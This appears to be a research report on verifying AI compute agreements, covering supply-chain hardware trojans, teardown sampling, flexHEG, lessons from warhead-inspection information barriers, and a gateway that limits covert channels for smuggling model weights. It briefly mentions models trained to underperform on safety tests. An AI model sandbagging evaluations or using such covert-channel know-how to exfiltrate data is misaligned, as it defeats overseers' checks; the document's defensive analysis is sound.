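The prover can learn from a published design what the verifier's equipment should do. It also needs to know that the device in its server room matches the design, and someone could tamper with the device at any step from the design to the running machine. For any software, programmers write source code, a compiler translates it into a program, and the device loads the program when it starts. For the hardware, engineers turn a circuit design into a chip layout, a factory makes the chip, and somebody installs the finished unit.

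Even if a tap runs no software, its designers describe its circuit in a kind of code, and a tool translates that description into a configuration file for the FPGA.

### From source code to a running program

The prover can start by having its own experts read the source code. They might find a function that sends data somewhere it shouldn't go, but a planted flaw can look like an ordinary mistake, and the verifier could call it a bug if anyone found it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists "no backdoors" and "no intentional security flaws" as separate requirements for a trustworthy monitoring device.

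Testing the device is not enough either. A tap could behave normally until it sees one particular 128-bit pattern in the traffic, and then start to leak. A tester checking a billion patterns per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a design meets a written specification for every possible input. This should be practical for a plain tap, because the specification is short: hash each slice of traffic, send the hash at the agreed time, and send nothing else. It would be much harder for a machine that has to replay a frontier model. The proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so a circuit whose logic has been proven correct could still leak information through its power consumption.

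The prover then has to check that the program on the device was built from the published source code. It can do this with a *reproducible build*, a set of instructions that produces exactly the same file whenever anyone follows it. The prover compiles the published code on its own computer, hashes the result, and compares the hash with that of the verifier's program.

A reproducible build normally requires both parties to use the same compiler. If someone has tampered with that compiler, it could add the same backdoor to both copies, and the hashes would still match. The prover could build the compiler from source, but it would need another compiler to do so. Chip design has a similar problem. According to HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, the industry relies on closed-source tools from outside companies, so a verifier that publishes its circuit design still can't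 publish the source code of the tools used to produce it.

Signed loading is meant to keep other programs off the device. Petrie and Aarne describe two existing protections. Secure Boot lets a device run only firmware (its low-level software) that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection makes the device refuse old versions, which might have known flaws. In an inspection, the device could require signatures from both the prover and the verifier, so neither could change the program alone.

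All of this depends on the chip working as designed. An altered chip could accept the correct signature and then run something else, or report the hash of the published program while running a different program.

### From the layout to the finished chip

A chip layout is a file that describes the shape and position of every transistor and wire. If the verifier publishes it, the prover can use its own tools to check that the layout matches the circuit design. Checking that a physical chip matches the design is harder. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with the code that describes its circuit as an open research problem in verification.

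With an off-the-shelf FPGA, the verifier can usually publish only the configuration, because the chip's layout belongs to the manufacturer. But an attacker at the factory would find it harder to target a particular part of the tap's circuit, because the factory makes the chip before anyone loads that circuit onto it.

NIST, the US standards agency, notes that most chip designers no longer own factories and rely on foundries abroad. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider what a single foundry employee with access to the design files, or an outsider who intercepted them, could do. The attacker in their study swaps one *standard cell*, a ready-made block that performs a small logic function, for another from the same library.

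The usual way to look for such a change is to grind or etch the chip down and photograph it with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues examined images of four chips, from an older 90-nanometre process to a 28-nanometre one. In every cell library, they found cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same. Most pairs are opposites: one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. Lookalikes were more common in the smaller processes, which suggests that better microscopes alone won't solve the problem.

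They then used the lookalikes to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core. The backdoor would give an attacker's program privileges it shouldn't have. Anyone can read the Ibex design, but they wouldn't find this backdoor there, because the attacker adds it after the design is finished. Someone who took the chip apart wouldn't see it in images like those in the study either.

Designers can work out which cells look alike and avoid them, with little effect on chip area or speed. Publication helps here because the prover can check the layout and refuse a chip that uses those cells.

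Publishing the design doesn't help against changes to the doping, the impurities in the silicon that determine how each transistor behaves. *CRESS* (2026), a study of how attackers reverse-engineer hardware, describes an earlier attack that alters only the mask controlling the doping, so that the chip leaks an encryption key through its power consumption. *CRESS* treats the change as invisible to a scanning electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues say that some microscope techniques do make doping visible, but that covering a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

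In a tap, this attack would probably hurt the verifier more than the prover. The prover supplies the tap's electricity, so it is in the best position to steal the verifier's signing key by measuring the tap's power consumption. But the attack shows that a chip can match its published layout and still do something its designers never intended.

Publishing the design may even save an attacker some work. According to *CRESS*, a foundry that wants to carry out the doping attack first has to find the right gates in the layout and work out what the surrounding circuits do. A labelled public design would give it this information. But a capable foundry could probably work it out anyway, so keeping the design secret would only slow it down.

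Designers can also try to arrange a layout so that an attacker has no room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest that tested this approach with a modern 7-nanometre process. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to secure a set of layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

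*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), finds that no single technique for checking chips is enough against a highly capable attacker, a finding Cankaya and colleagues cite. The paper recommends combining several techniques and using the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most damage. It also suggests having neutral authorities do the checking, although the prover would then have to trust another inspector.

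### How many units to take apart

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so the prover can only check a sample this way. Laboratories usually reserve destructive tests for small samples, high-risk batches and parts that already look suspicious, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). Dorschel and colleagues say that methods that leave the chip intact either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail.

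The calculation is the same as for sampled records, except that a teardown can miss a change. If someone has altered a fraction p of the units, the prover takes apart n at random, and each teardown recognises an altered unit with probability d, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 1% of the units are altered and every teardown recognises an altered unit, 300 teardowns will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The result is much worse if recognition is unreliable:

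| Chance that a teardown recognises an altered unit | Chance of finding one in 300 teardowns | Teardowns needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | about 300 |
| 50% | 78% | about 600 |
| 10% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The middle rows assume that each teardown is an independent chance to spot the change. This is reasonable if misses come from blurry images or tired analysts. If the microscope can't show the change at all, the bottom row applies no matter how many chips the prover destroys.

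Even if the teardowns find nothing, a few units could also still be bad, and a thief needs only one. A site has only about 150 taps at its edge, so the prover would need extra units to do 300 teardowns.

The prover could ask the verifier to deliver 3,000 units, choose 150 at random to install, and take the others apart. If only one unit had been altered, there would be a 95% chance that it was among those taken apart. The prover has to choose after delivery, or the verifier could put the altered unit among those to be installed. Cankaya prices taps at roughly $5,900 each with optical parts, so 3,000 units would cost about $18 million. The hardware is affordable, since that is around 0.2% of the price of the data centre. The laboratory work may not be affordable, because the prover would have to examine 2,850 chips, each of which takes many hours on expensive equipment.

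Extra teardowns are most useful against a verifier that has altered only a few units. If someone changes a mask at the factory, every chip made with that mask carries the change, so one teardown would find it if the microscope can show it at all, and more would add nothing. A radio transmitter hidden on a circuit board, by contrast, is fairly easy to recognise but may be in only one box. X-rays can reveal some physical irregularities, so the prover could scan every unit before installation and may not need to destroy any.

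### One chip that every side trusts

The most ambitious proposal for an open device is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose that a device attached to each AI chip take the place of a third party, since rival states may never find one they all trust.

The device has two main parts, a *guarantee processor* and a tamper-proof enclosure around that processor and the AI chip. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can read all the data and instructions that pass through. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and the parties can also choose to have it permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without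 revealing the exact amount.

A guarantee processor requires the prover to expose more data than a tap at the edge of the site does. The tap reads what enters and leaves the site, but a guarantee processor reads the data going in and out of every chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the whole design to be open source and auditable. They also want the supply chain secured and monitored to the satisfaction of everyone involved, rather than relying on publication alone.

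Updates make the prover's checking harder. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device might have to install new firmware about every three months or else block the AI chip from working. The prover would have to review and rebuild the program each time. Petrie and Aarne would allow only updates that enough of the agreed parties had approved. The prover could ask to be one of those parties and to have a veto, but if it blocked updates for too long, its own chips might stop working.

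Open-source security chips already exist. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the proposal, cites OpenTitan and Caliptra. Both are designs for a *root of trust*, a component that checks a machine's software as it starts. They show that engineers can develop a security chip in the open, but checking software at startup is a much smaller job than monitoring everything an AI chip does.

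Cankaya advises researchers to give jointly trusted processors a much lower priority. In his system draft, he argues that nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden changes, such as those made by doping attacks. Even a perfect processor would depend on other complicated parts, such as the signal processors that turn light from a fibre into bits. He says securing the supply chain for such parts takes years, even if only one country has to trust them. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades on jointly trusted electronics and, by his account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

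He would rather have each side rely on its own processors and check the other side's results, as in the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much to build as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

FlexHEG would take longer, at least in its most secure form. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if the device were built into AI chips, those chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the replacement would finish at the end of 2028 at the earliest, and they wanted the system ready by 2027. This is one reason they also consider devices that could be added to existing chips. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the gateway, since building a demonstration device is much less work than getting equipment running in every data centre.

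The two groups disagree less than Cankaya's advice suggests. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions of FlexHEG may have to compromise on security. Cankaya and colleagues accept that an open design and supply chain would add protection to their gateway, but they don't want its security to depend on them. For a prover that has to admit equipment in the next few years, the gateway is the safer approach, because the prover doesn't need to know whether the verifier's chip is compromised. But FlexHEG could stop a chip from breaking a rule, which a tap can't do because it only records evidence for later.

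### What the verifier has to keep secret

A verifier could publish every circuit and still want to hide its test questions, choice of samples and alarm thresholds. The obvious compromise is to commit to them before the inspection and reveal them afterwards.

The choice of which records to sample only has to stay secret until the prover has committed to its records. But if the verifier makes the choice alone, it might pick the records that contain the most valuable secrets. Having the verifier commit to its choice would show that it didn't change the choice later, but wouldn't show that it chose at random.

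A coin-flip protocol solves this. Cankaya and colleagues use one to generate random numbers for their gateway, and the same idea would work for sampling. Once the prover has committed to its records, each party picks a random string and sends the other a commitment to it. They then reveal both strings and combine them bit by bit:

s = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are the two strings, and each bit of s is 1 if the corresponding bits of a and b differ. The parties use s to choose which records to examine, and s is random as long as at least one of them picked its string at random. A party that sees the other's string first could refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the result, so the agreement has to treat refusal as a violation.

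If the verifier could change the tolerance for a replay after seeing the result, it could make an honest developer fail. Committing to the tolerance in advance prevents this, but the verifier could still choose one so strict that honest runs fail. To limit this risk, the parties could publish an acceptable range and keep only the exact value secret. Where exact replay is possible, they don't need a tolerance.

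Test questions are the hardest to handle. Petrie and colleagues would like to verify a model's score on a safety test without revealing the model, but they say that designing tests that still work on a model trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem. Publishing the questions would make this kind of cheating easier. If the verifier commits to the questions, it can later prove that it didn't swap them by revealing them, but it can't safely reuse a question after that. It could reveal a random tenth after each inspection and replace only those.

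A commitment also doesn't show that the secret material is harmless. A program that copies the model weights can be hashed like any other program. The prover should insist on seeing the program that runs the test and allow the verifier to hide only a list of questions in a fixed format. The prover could then review and rebuild the program as it would any other published code.

The questions might still be designed to extract information, for example by asking the model to repeat its training data. So the prover also has to limit how much information the results can carry, as it does with verdicts on sampled records. With 1,000 questions, marking each answer right or wrong could reveal up to 1,000 bits, but reporting only the total score could reveal at most about 10.

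## What arms inspections show about trusting inspectors

Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A country that lets foreign inspectors measure one of its warheads wants to be sure their equipment won't reveal how the warhead works, because that could help others build or improve their own.

The researchers have learned mostly from laboratories and exercises. US treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia concentrated on missiles and bombers rather than warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of checking a warhead without exposing its design. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. It allowed inspectors to use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

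### Authentication and certification

In arms control, the prover is called the *host*. The host and the inspector both have to trust the measuring device. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines *authentication* as how the inspector gains confidence that the device works as it should and that nobody has tampered with it. It defines *certification* as how the host gains confidence that the device is safe to use near a weapon and doesn't store or transmit secrets. An inspected AI developer is in the host's position, so its reverse trust problem is one of certification.

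The two sides want much the same kind of device. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2012) lists the design principles that matter to each side. The two lists are nearly identical, and both include simple, open equipment with no "black boxes".

The host and the inspector each want to be the last to handle the device. The host wants to examine it just before use, in case the inspector has hidden a transmitter inside. But the host could use that examination to alter the device so that it gives false readings. The inspector therefore wants to check it after the host has finished, which would give the inspector another chance to hide a transmitter.

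New START mostly settled this in the host's favour. Inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with the inspector present, and kept it in a host-controlled building between visits. Inspectors could test whether the detector responded to a radioactive source, but did little to check whether its software had been changed. Geelhood (2001) warns that testing with a source can miss a hidden feature that stays inactive until triggered. Vavrek and colleagues expect a treaty that covers warheads to need stricter checks.

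### Choosing a device by lot

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that would satisfy both sides:

1. The host and the inspector design the device together.
2. The host examines several identical copies.
3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. At home, the inspector can test those copies in any way it likes, including taking them apart.
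5. The two sides test the chosen device together at the host's site and then use it.

The host has examined every copy, so it has also examined the one in use. The inspector hasn't, but a host that tampered with some copies couldn't know which ones the inspector would take home. If the host alters k of n copies and the inspector takes one home, the chance that an altered copy goes into use while the inspector takes home a clean one is

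(k ÷ n) × (n − k) ÷ (n − 1)

If a teardown always reveals an alteration, a host with ten copies does best by altering five. It then has a 28% chance of cheating undetected and a 50% chance of being caught because the inspector takes home an altered copy. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host's best chance of cheating undetected falls to about 13%.

For AI equipment, the two sides could select units at random, using the coin-flip protocol described earlier, and each take apart some of the unused ones. Neither would then need to inspect the unit in use privately. However, the odds of detecting tampering this way may not be good enough for the prover. MacArthur and colleagues say that a host needs total confidence that nothing will leak, while an inspector only needs "appropriate" confidence in the reading. They also acknowledge that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive,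 because both sides have to guard the equipment at every step.

Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the inspector could instead test the same device before handing it over and after getting it back. The inspector feeds it a secret sequence of random settings each time and compares the results. Radiation readings vary by chance, so the comparison allows for noise:

χ²/ν = (1 ÷ J) × Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² ÷ (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

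Here pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the first and second counts in energy channel j, and J is the number of channels. The result should be about 1 if the readings differ only by chance, and much higher if someone has tampered with the device.

In one of their simulated attacks, the device counted 10% of the gamma rays twice during inspection hours, so a host could remove 10% of the nuclear material from a warhead without changing the reading. The attack altered a software library that the measuring program loads, so a hash of the program's own source code would still have matched. The method detected both kinds of tampering the team tried. But the inspector needs to get the device back after the host has controlled it, and a host may refuse to release a device that has recorded its secrets.

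### What an information barrier does

An *information barrier* is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. Norway and the United Kingdom began developing one together in 2007. In its later form, it works like this:

1. The host presents a sealed container that it says holds plutonium.
2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. These reveal the mix of isotopes (variants of an element) in the plutonium, which the host may want to keep secret.
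3. An electronic unit calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and compares it with an agreed threshold.
4. The unit reports only whether the plutonium passes or fails.

The first version showed a green or red light and then immediately deleted the measurements.

Even a result this small can give away a secret. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues of Sandia National Laboratories work out how much in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. If X is the secret and Y is what the inspector sees, a perfect barrier satisfies

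p(X | Y) = p(X)

Seeing the result doesn't change what the inspector believes about the secret, which is only possible if the result is unrelated to the secret.

In the paper's example, a genuine item contains caesium and either cobalt or yttrium, and the host wants to hide which. The barrier outputs only "valid" or "invalid". But if the inspector already knows that the item is either genuine with cobalt or fake with yttrium, the verdict also reveals the second material. At one tolerance setting, the verdict could leak nearly 0.8 bits of a 1-bit secret. A tighter tolerance leaked very little and still gave the inspector useful evidence about whether the item was genuine.

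An AI inspection could leak information in the same way. If a rival knows that a developer uses one of two training methods, and only one of them could comply with a rule, a "pass" reveals the method. Limiting the number of bits released doesn't prevent this, so the prover also has to consider what someone who already knows a lot about its work could learn from each verdict.

### The exercises in Norway and Britain

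Norway and the United Kingdom built two prototypes of the barrier from a joint design, as they describe in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one, and two Norwegian research institutes built the other.

They tried both in June 2009, in an exercise in Norway where inspectors followed the dismantling of a mock bomb. To avoid exposing real weapon secrets, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector. A cobalt source stood in for plutonium, and the barrier confirmed its presence all four times the inspectors used it.

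The barrier consists of separate modules made from ordinary commercial parts. Before the barrier is used, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module and then take the original away to check it. After use, the inspector can check every module except the one that processed the data. The host has good reason to keep that module because it has handled the host's secrets, but a cheating host would also especially want to alter it. An AI developer would probably want the same rule for machines that have held its model weights, which would prevent the verifier from taking them away to examine.

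The exercise left the hardest parts for later. The participants only pretended to authenticate and certify the inspection equipment. None of their measurements could show that the object was the declared weapon when the process began, a difficulty they call the *initialization problem*.

The partners then tested the barrier on real plutonium in 2012. They also wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level language and one in assembly code, to learn which would be easier to authenticate. But in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments still describe the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

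### Controlling what inspectors see

The exercises also tested *managed access*, the procedures a host uses to let outsiders into a sensitive site without showing them more than necessary. In 2009, the host took the inspectors' phones and watches and searched the inspectors with a metal detector. Escorts accompanied them, covers hid sensitive objects, and the host's staff operated the measuring equipment while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could write only on numbered notepads, which the host collected and read before the inspectors left.

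A host can't check what an inspector remembers, so the covers probably protected more than the notepads did. The escorts couldn't always keep up. At times inspectors outnumbered hosts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

The hosts also noticed that answers that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined. They suggested agreeing to requests only in principle until they had seen all of them. That would be harder in an AI inspection that continues for years, because the prover can't know what the verifier will ask next.

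A second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, showed what can happen if hosts are too cautious. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and wait for the inspectors to make requests. The hosts didn't provide building plans and wouldn't discuss how the weapon containers were made. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and couldn't work out how to inspect it properly. The hosts protected their secrets, but in a real inspection they would have given the other side little reason to trust them.

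Disagreements over equipment can also lead one side to doubt the other's sincerity. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an exercise in which the host wanted an equal say in authentication, partly because mistakes could make it look guilty. The inspectors found this intrusive. When they refused to explain their decisions, the host began to doubt that they wanted to cooperate. An agreement should therefore specify in advance which decisions the verifier has to justify.

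### How simple a trustworthy device has to be

The barrier researchers would like to use electronics that both sides can inspect completely. Modern chips are unsuitable because they contain millions of parts too small for X-rays to show. One proposal, called *vintage verification*, uses computers from the 1980s, whose chips have fewer and larger parts. A saboteur would also have had to tamper with these chips decades before the inspection.

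Kowitt and colleagues go further and use no digital chips. Their barrier has about 500 resistors, transistors and similar components, each around a centimetre in size. It works because different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies. The equipment fires pulses of neutrons at the object. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy.

A capacitor starts charging after each pulse, and the circuit uses its rising voltage as a clock, letting the detector's signal through during the agreed period and diverting it to ground at all other times. A row of lights shows how many neutrons arrived in that period, but never the full range of measurements. Only 15 components carry the raw signal, so the host can focus its search for leaks on those. In a test, the device could tell highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine weapon part, from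 depleted uranium, standing in for a fake.

Even this device isn't easy to trust completely. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious component at the factory or during shipping. They haven't worked out how many parts each side should test, or how to check the detector, the power supply and the cables.

Cankaya's system draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". More recent work gives little reason to think this has changed. Vavrek and colleagues call authentication an open problem, and Kowitt and colleagues say that current techniques can't rule out undeclared logic in complex chips, including FPGAs, the chips proposed for network taps.

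This weakens the claim that taps are easy to trust because they are simple. A tap's task is simple, but the FPGA it runs on is far more complicated than the task requires. The prover would still have to wonder about the parts of the chip that the tap doesn't use.

However, the finding is about proving that a device is clean, and a host may not need that proof if it can contain the device inside its own building. The inspector can't rely on containment, because it has to believe a reading from a machine that the host has had in its possession. The review is therefore a strong argument against relying on a tap's simplicity, but a much weaker one against letting a well-contained tap into the building.

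### Comparing warheads without learning their design

An information barrier has to handle the secret measurement, even if only briefly. In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that never records it, based on the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The test compares a warhead with one the inspector already accepts as genuine, such as one from a randomly chosen missile.

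Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 700 at another. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors at those points with counts of 700 and 300. After the test, both detectors should show about 1,000. If a second warhead tested the same way is different, some totals will be wrong. If it matches, the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead, to stop the host from loading false counts that hide a fake.

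*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that demonstrated key parts of this method. Its detectors weren't electronic, which removes the usual risk of electronic tampering and snooping.

Kowitt and colleagues add a simpler protection to their analog barrier. The host places a sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the neutron beam and leaves it there for both measurements. If the two objects match, the counts should match too, but the inspector can't tell how much of the absorption comes from the sheet and how much from the weapon. An earlier paper on this approach, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), concedes that it is weaker than zero knowledge, because it aims to protect most useful information but not necessarily all. The two sides would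 have to agree on a measurement long enough to expose a fake but short enough to keep the inspector from learning too much.

Comparing two objects suits warheads because a country may have many of the same type. An AI developer's training runs may all differ, so there may be no approved run to compare them with. Zero-knowledge proofs for AI computations instead have to show that a particular calculation was correct.

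### Where the comparison with AI fails

Warhead inspections are rare. Even the IAEA's broader reviews of national nuclear programmes reach conclusions only about once a year, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reports. AI inspections would run continuously and could involve thousands of checks. Hosts can guard a few visitors for a few days, but a permanent inspection would need permanent escorts or equipment that runs unattended. Leaks too small to matter in one check could also add up over thousands.

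The question in a warhead inspection is also fixed. Kowitt and colleagues expect treaty negotiators to agree in advance on when the circuit will count neutrons. AI rules would probably change as models and training methods changed, and each new program for the inspection machines would need its own certification. A 500-part circuit that can count neutrons is also too simple to replay a language model.

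Warhead researchers are also looking for more flexible equipment. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents an information barrier that its users can reprogram, but a device is harder to trust when its program can be changed.

The AI developer is better off than a country under arms inspection. Radiation measurements always contain some noise, which can hide small changes to a reading, but a network tap's hashes contain none, so the developer can check them exactly.

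The developer can also usually publish its training methods, as the AI Futures Project recommends. A nuclear-armed host has less freedom because, as Norway and the United Kingdom point out, giving inspectors unrestricted access to warheads would breach the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, even if the host agreed to it.

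## Controlling what the inspector's equipment can send out

Even if nobody can prove the verifier's device is clean, the prover can try to control everything that comes out of it. The most detailed plan for doing this at an AI data centre is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Each side relies on its own processors inside the gateway and checks the other's. The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones that either can inspect.

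The most important of these is the *passive splitter*, a piece of glass that divides the light from one fibre between two others. Both outgoing fibres carry the same signal, so the prover can see exactly what the verifier receives.

### One packet on its way out

Suppose a model's answer to a customer's question is leaving the data centre. The answer travels in packets, each with a payload that holds a piece of the answer and a header that holds port numbers and other delivery details.

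The packet first reaches an *active warden*, a device that rewrites traffic to remove hidden messages. The warden overwrites header fields that can take almost any value, because a sender could hide data in them. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks its own port number, and it could signal one bit by choosing 5000 instead of 5001. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this choice alone could carry about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

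Predictable values would close the hidden channel but make connections easier to hijack, because some of the fields protect a connection only if outsiders can't guess them. So the warden needs a source of random numbers. If the prover supplied them, it could hide messages in them. If the verifier supplied them, its equipment could write stolen secrets into the headers of ordinary traffic, where an accomplice further along the route might be able to read them.

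The two sides therefore generate the numbers together, using the coin-flip protocol described earlier. Both must commit before either reveals anything, so that neither can adjust its choice to the other's. Suppose the prover revealed the string 0110 while the verifier was still free to choose. Combining two strings gives a 1 wherever they differ, so a verifier that wanted 1111 could pick 1001.

The gateway prepares these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for a coin flip, and it uses them strictly in order. Each side watches the warden's output through a splitter and checks that each field contains the right number. Because the verifier also knows the numbers, they protect connections from outsiders but not from the verifier.

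The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could carry a message. Another processor hashes the payload, usually together with the payloads of other packets. The packet continues towards the customer, while the hash goes to the verifier on a separate fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of the hash.

### Why the hash is safe and its timing isn't

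The prover can recompute every hash from the payload, so a malicious processor that replaced a hash with a secret would produce a mismatch.

The verifier could still try to guess what a correct hash stands for. Cankaya and colleagues imagine an attacker with a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, which could try about 5.2 × 10²⁰ inputs in a month. If only about 1,000 words or word pieces could plausibly come next at each point in a text, the longest sequence it could search completely has n tokens, where

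1,000ⁿ = 5.2 × 10²⁰

This gives n ≈ 6.9. A thousand such chips would raise n by only one token, so the recommended ten tokens per packet leave a comfortable margin. Hashing 100 packets together would make guessing infeasible even with one token per packet.

The prover could also keep readable text from the gateway by encrypting the data centre's internal traffic. The gateway would hash the encrypted version, and the prover would store the keys for later checks. A malicious gateway would then have much less to steal. However, a prover that chooses its own encryption keys could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys with another coin flip. The prover would then have to make sure that the verifier didn't also learn the finished keys.

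A malicious processor can't choose the hash, but it can choose when to send it. If it can send each hash at any of n moments that a receiver can tell apart, each hash carries up to

log₂(n) bits

If the processor can send each hash at either of two moments, its choice can carry one bit. A site with 100,000 GPUs that made one hash per hundred tokens would send 2 million hashes a second, so the timing could hide 2 megabits per second in a stream of correct hashes. The processor could also hide data in the order of the hashes. Ten hashes can be sent in 3,628,800 different orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits. The processor might also vary the light, for example by adding a wavelength that the prover's receiver doesn't detect.

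For this reason the prover controls the last stage before the hashes leave, which Cankaya and colleagues call the *Timing Warden*. It receives the hashes and sends them out again on its own schedule. Cankaya's system draft explains how such a stage can also remove hidden light signals. The stage turns the incoming light into electrical bits, then uses the prover's own laser to turn those bits back into light, so anything that isn't part of the bits is lost.

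The Timing Warden could also stop false hashes from leaving the building by holding each hash until the prover's own calculation confirmed it. A splitter lets the prover see a false hash only as it goes past, and about 313 false hashes could carry a 10-kilobyte description of a training method. At 2 million hashes a second, sending them would take less than a millisecond. The prover would need hashing hardware as fast as the verifier's, which should be affordable because the taps are cheap compared with the data centre.

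### How the verifier checks the prover's stage

The Timing Warden is a prover's device that sits between the verifier and its evidence. A cheating prover could use it to replace the hash of a forbidden record with the hash of an innocent one. So the verifier gets a splitter too, on the fibre that leaves the Timing Warden. The verifier's hash processor compares the hashes coming out with the ones it sent in. It accepts the agreed delay, but a changed, missing or extra hash shows that the prover has interfered.

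The hash processor then has to report the mismatch, and a malicious one could use false alarms to send out coded information. The prover would want a limit on alarms, like the limit on faults that Cankaya proposes for equipment rigged to break down.

Both checks depend on light travelling in only one direction. Optical isolators, which block light travelling backwards, stop the prover from using its copy of the signal to interfere with the verifier's line. For the link that carries the verifier's requests into the auditing environment, Cankaya recommends a stricter design, in which the sending end has a laser but no receiver and the receiving end has a light sensor but no laser. The prover can put splitters on either side of the one-way section and watch for any light going the wrong way.

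A one-way link out of the gateway also stops the verifier from sending instructions to a malicious device along that fibre. But the gateway also reads incoming traffic, so the verifier could pose as a customer and hide instructions in an ordinary request. The proposal by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre. The prover should therefore assume that the verifier can tell its device exactly what to look for.

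### Leaks that bypass the fibre

The splitters and the Timing Warden control only what leaves through the fibre. A malicious device might also transmit by radio, by sound or through its power cable. MIRI's survey of side channels, which Cankaya published in May 2026, is the main attempt to work out how to close these routes at an AI data centre. He spent three weeks reading existing research and didn't build anything. He was concerned with a cheating prover, so in his survey the verifier installs the defences around the prover's machines.

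The calculations start from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise. A defender can lower C by weakening the signal or adding noise. For example, to limit a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the defender has to keep the signal about 62 decibels below the noise, or about 1.4 million times weaker.

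The survey's target for the total leak is single-digit kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. Cankaya estimates that the parts needed would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight server racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. He is least sure about the price of the power filters. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections, and each inspection of ten randomly chosen racks would dismantle or destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

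The last column of this table indicates whether each defence would also work against a device that the verifier had tampered with. These answers are inferences from how each defence works.

| Channel | Highest rates in the survey | Proposed defence | Would it contain the verifier's device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kilobits per second at very close range; 100 through a 15 cm concrete wall | Metal enclosure, jamming, antennas that listen for hidden signals | The enclosure would; jamming and listening only if the prover controls them |
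| Sound in air | 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 metres; 180 at 6 metres | Metal panels, jamming, microphones | The panels would |
| Sound in solids | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-damping mounts | Yes |
| Power cables | Several megabits per second | Filters, with added noise at the low frequencies they let through | The filters would; the noise only if the prover makes it |
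| Cooling water | 4 megabits per second as sound; hundreds of kilobits as voltage (an estimate) | Letting the water fall through air, electrical grounding | Yes |
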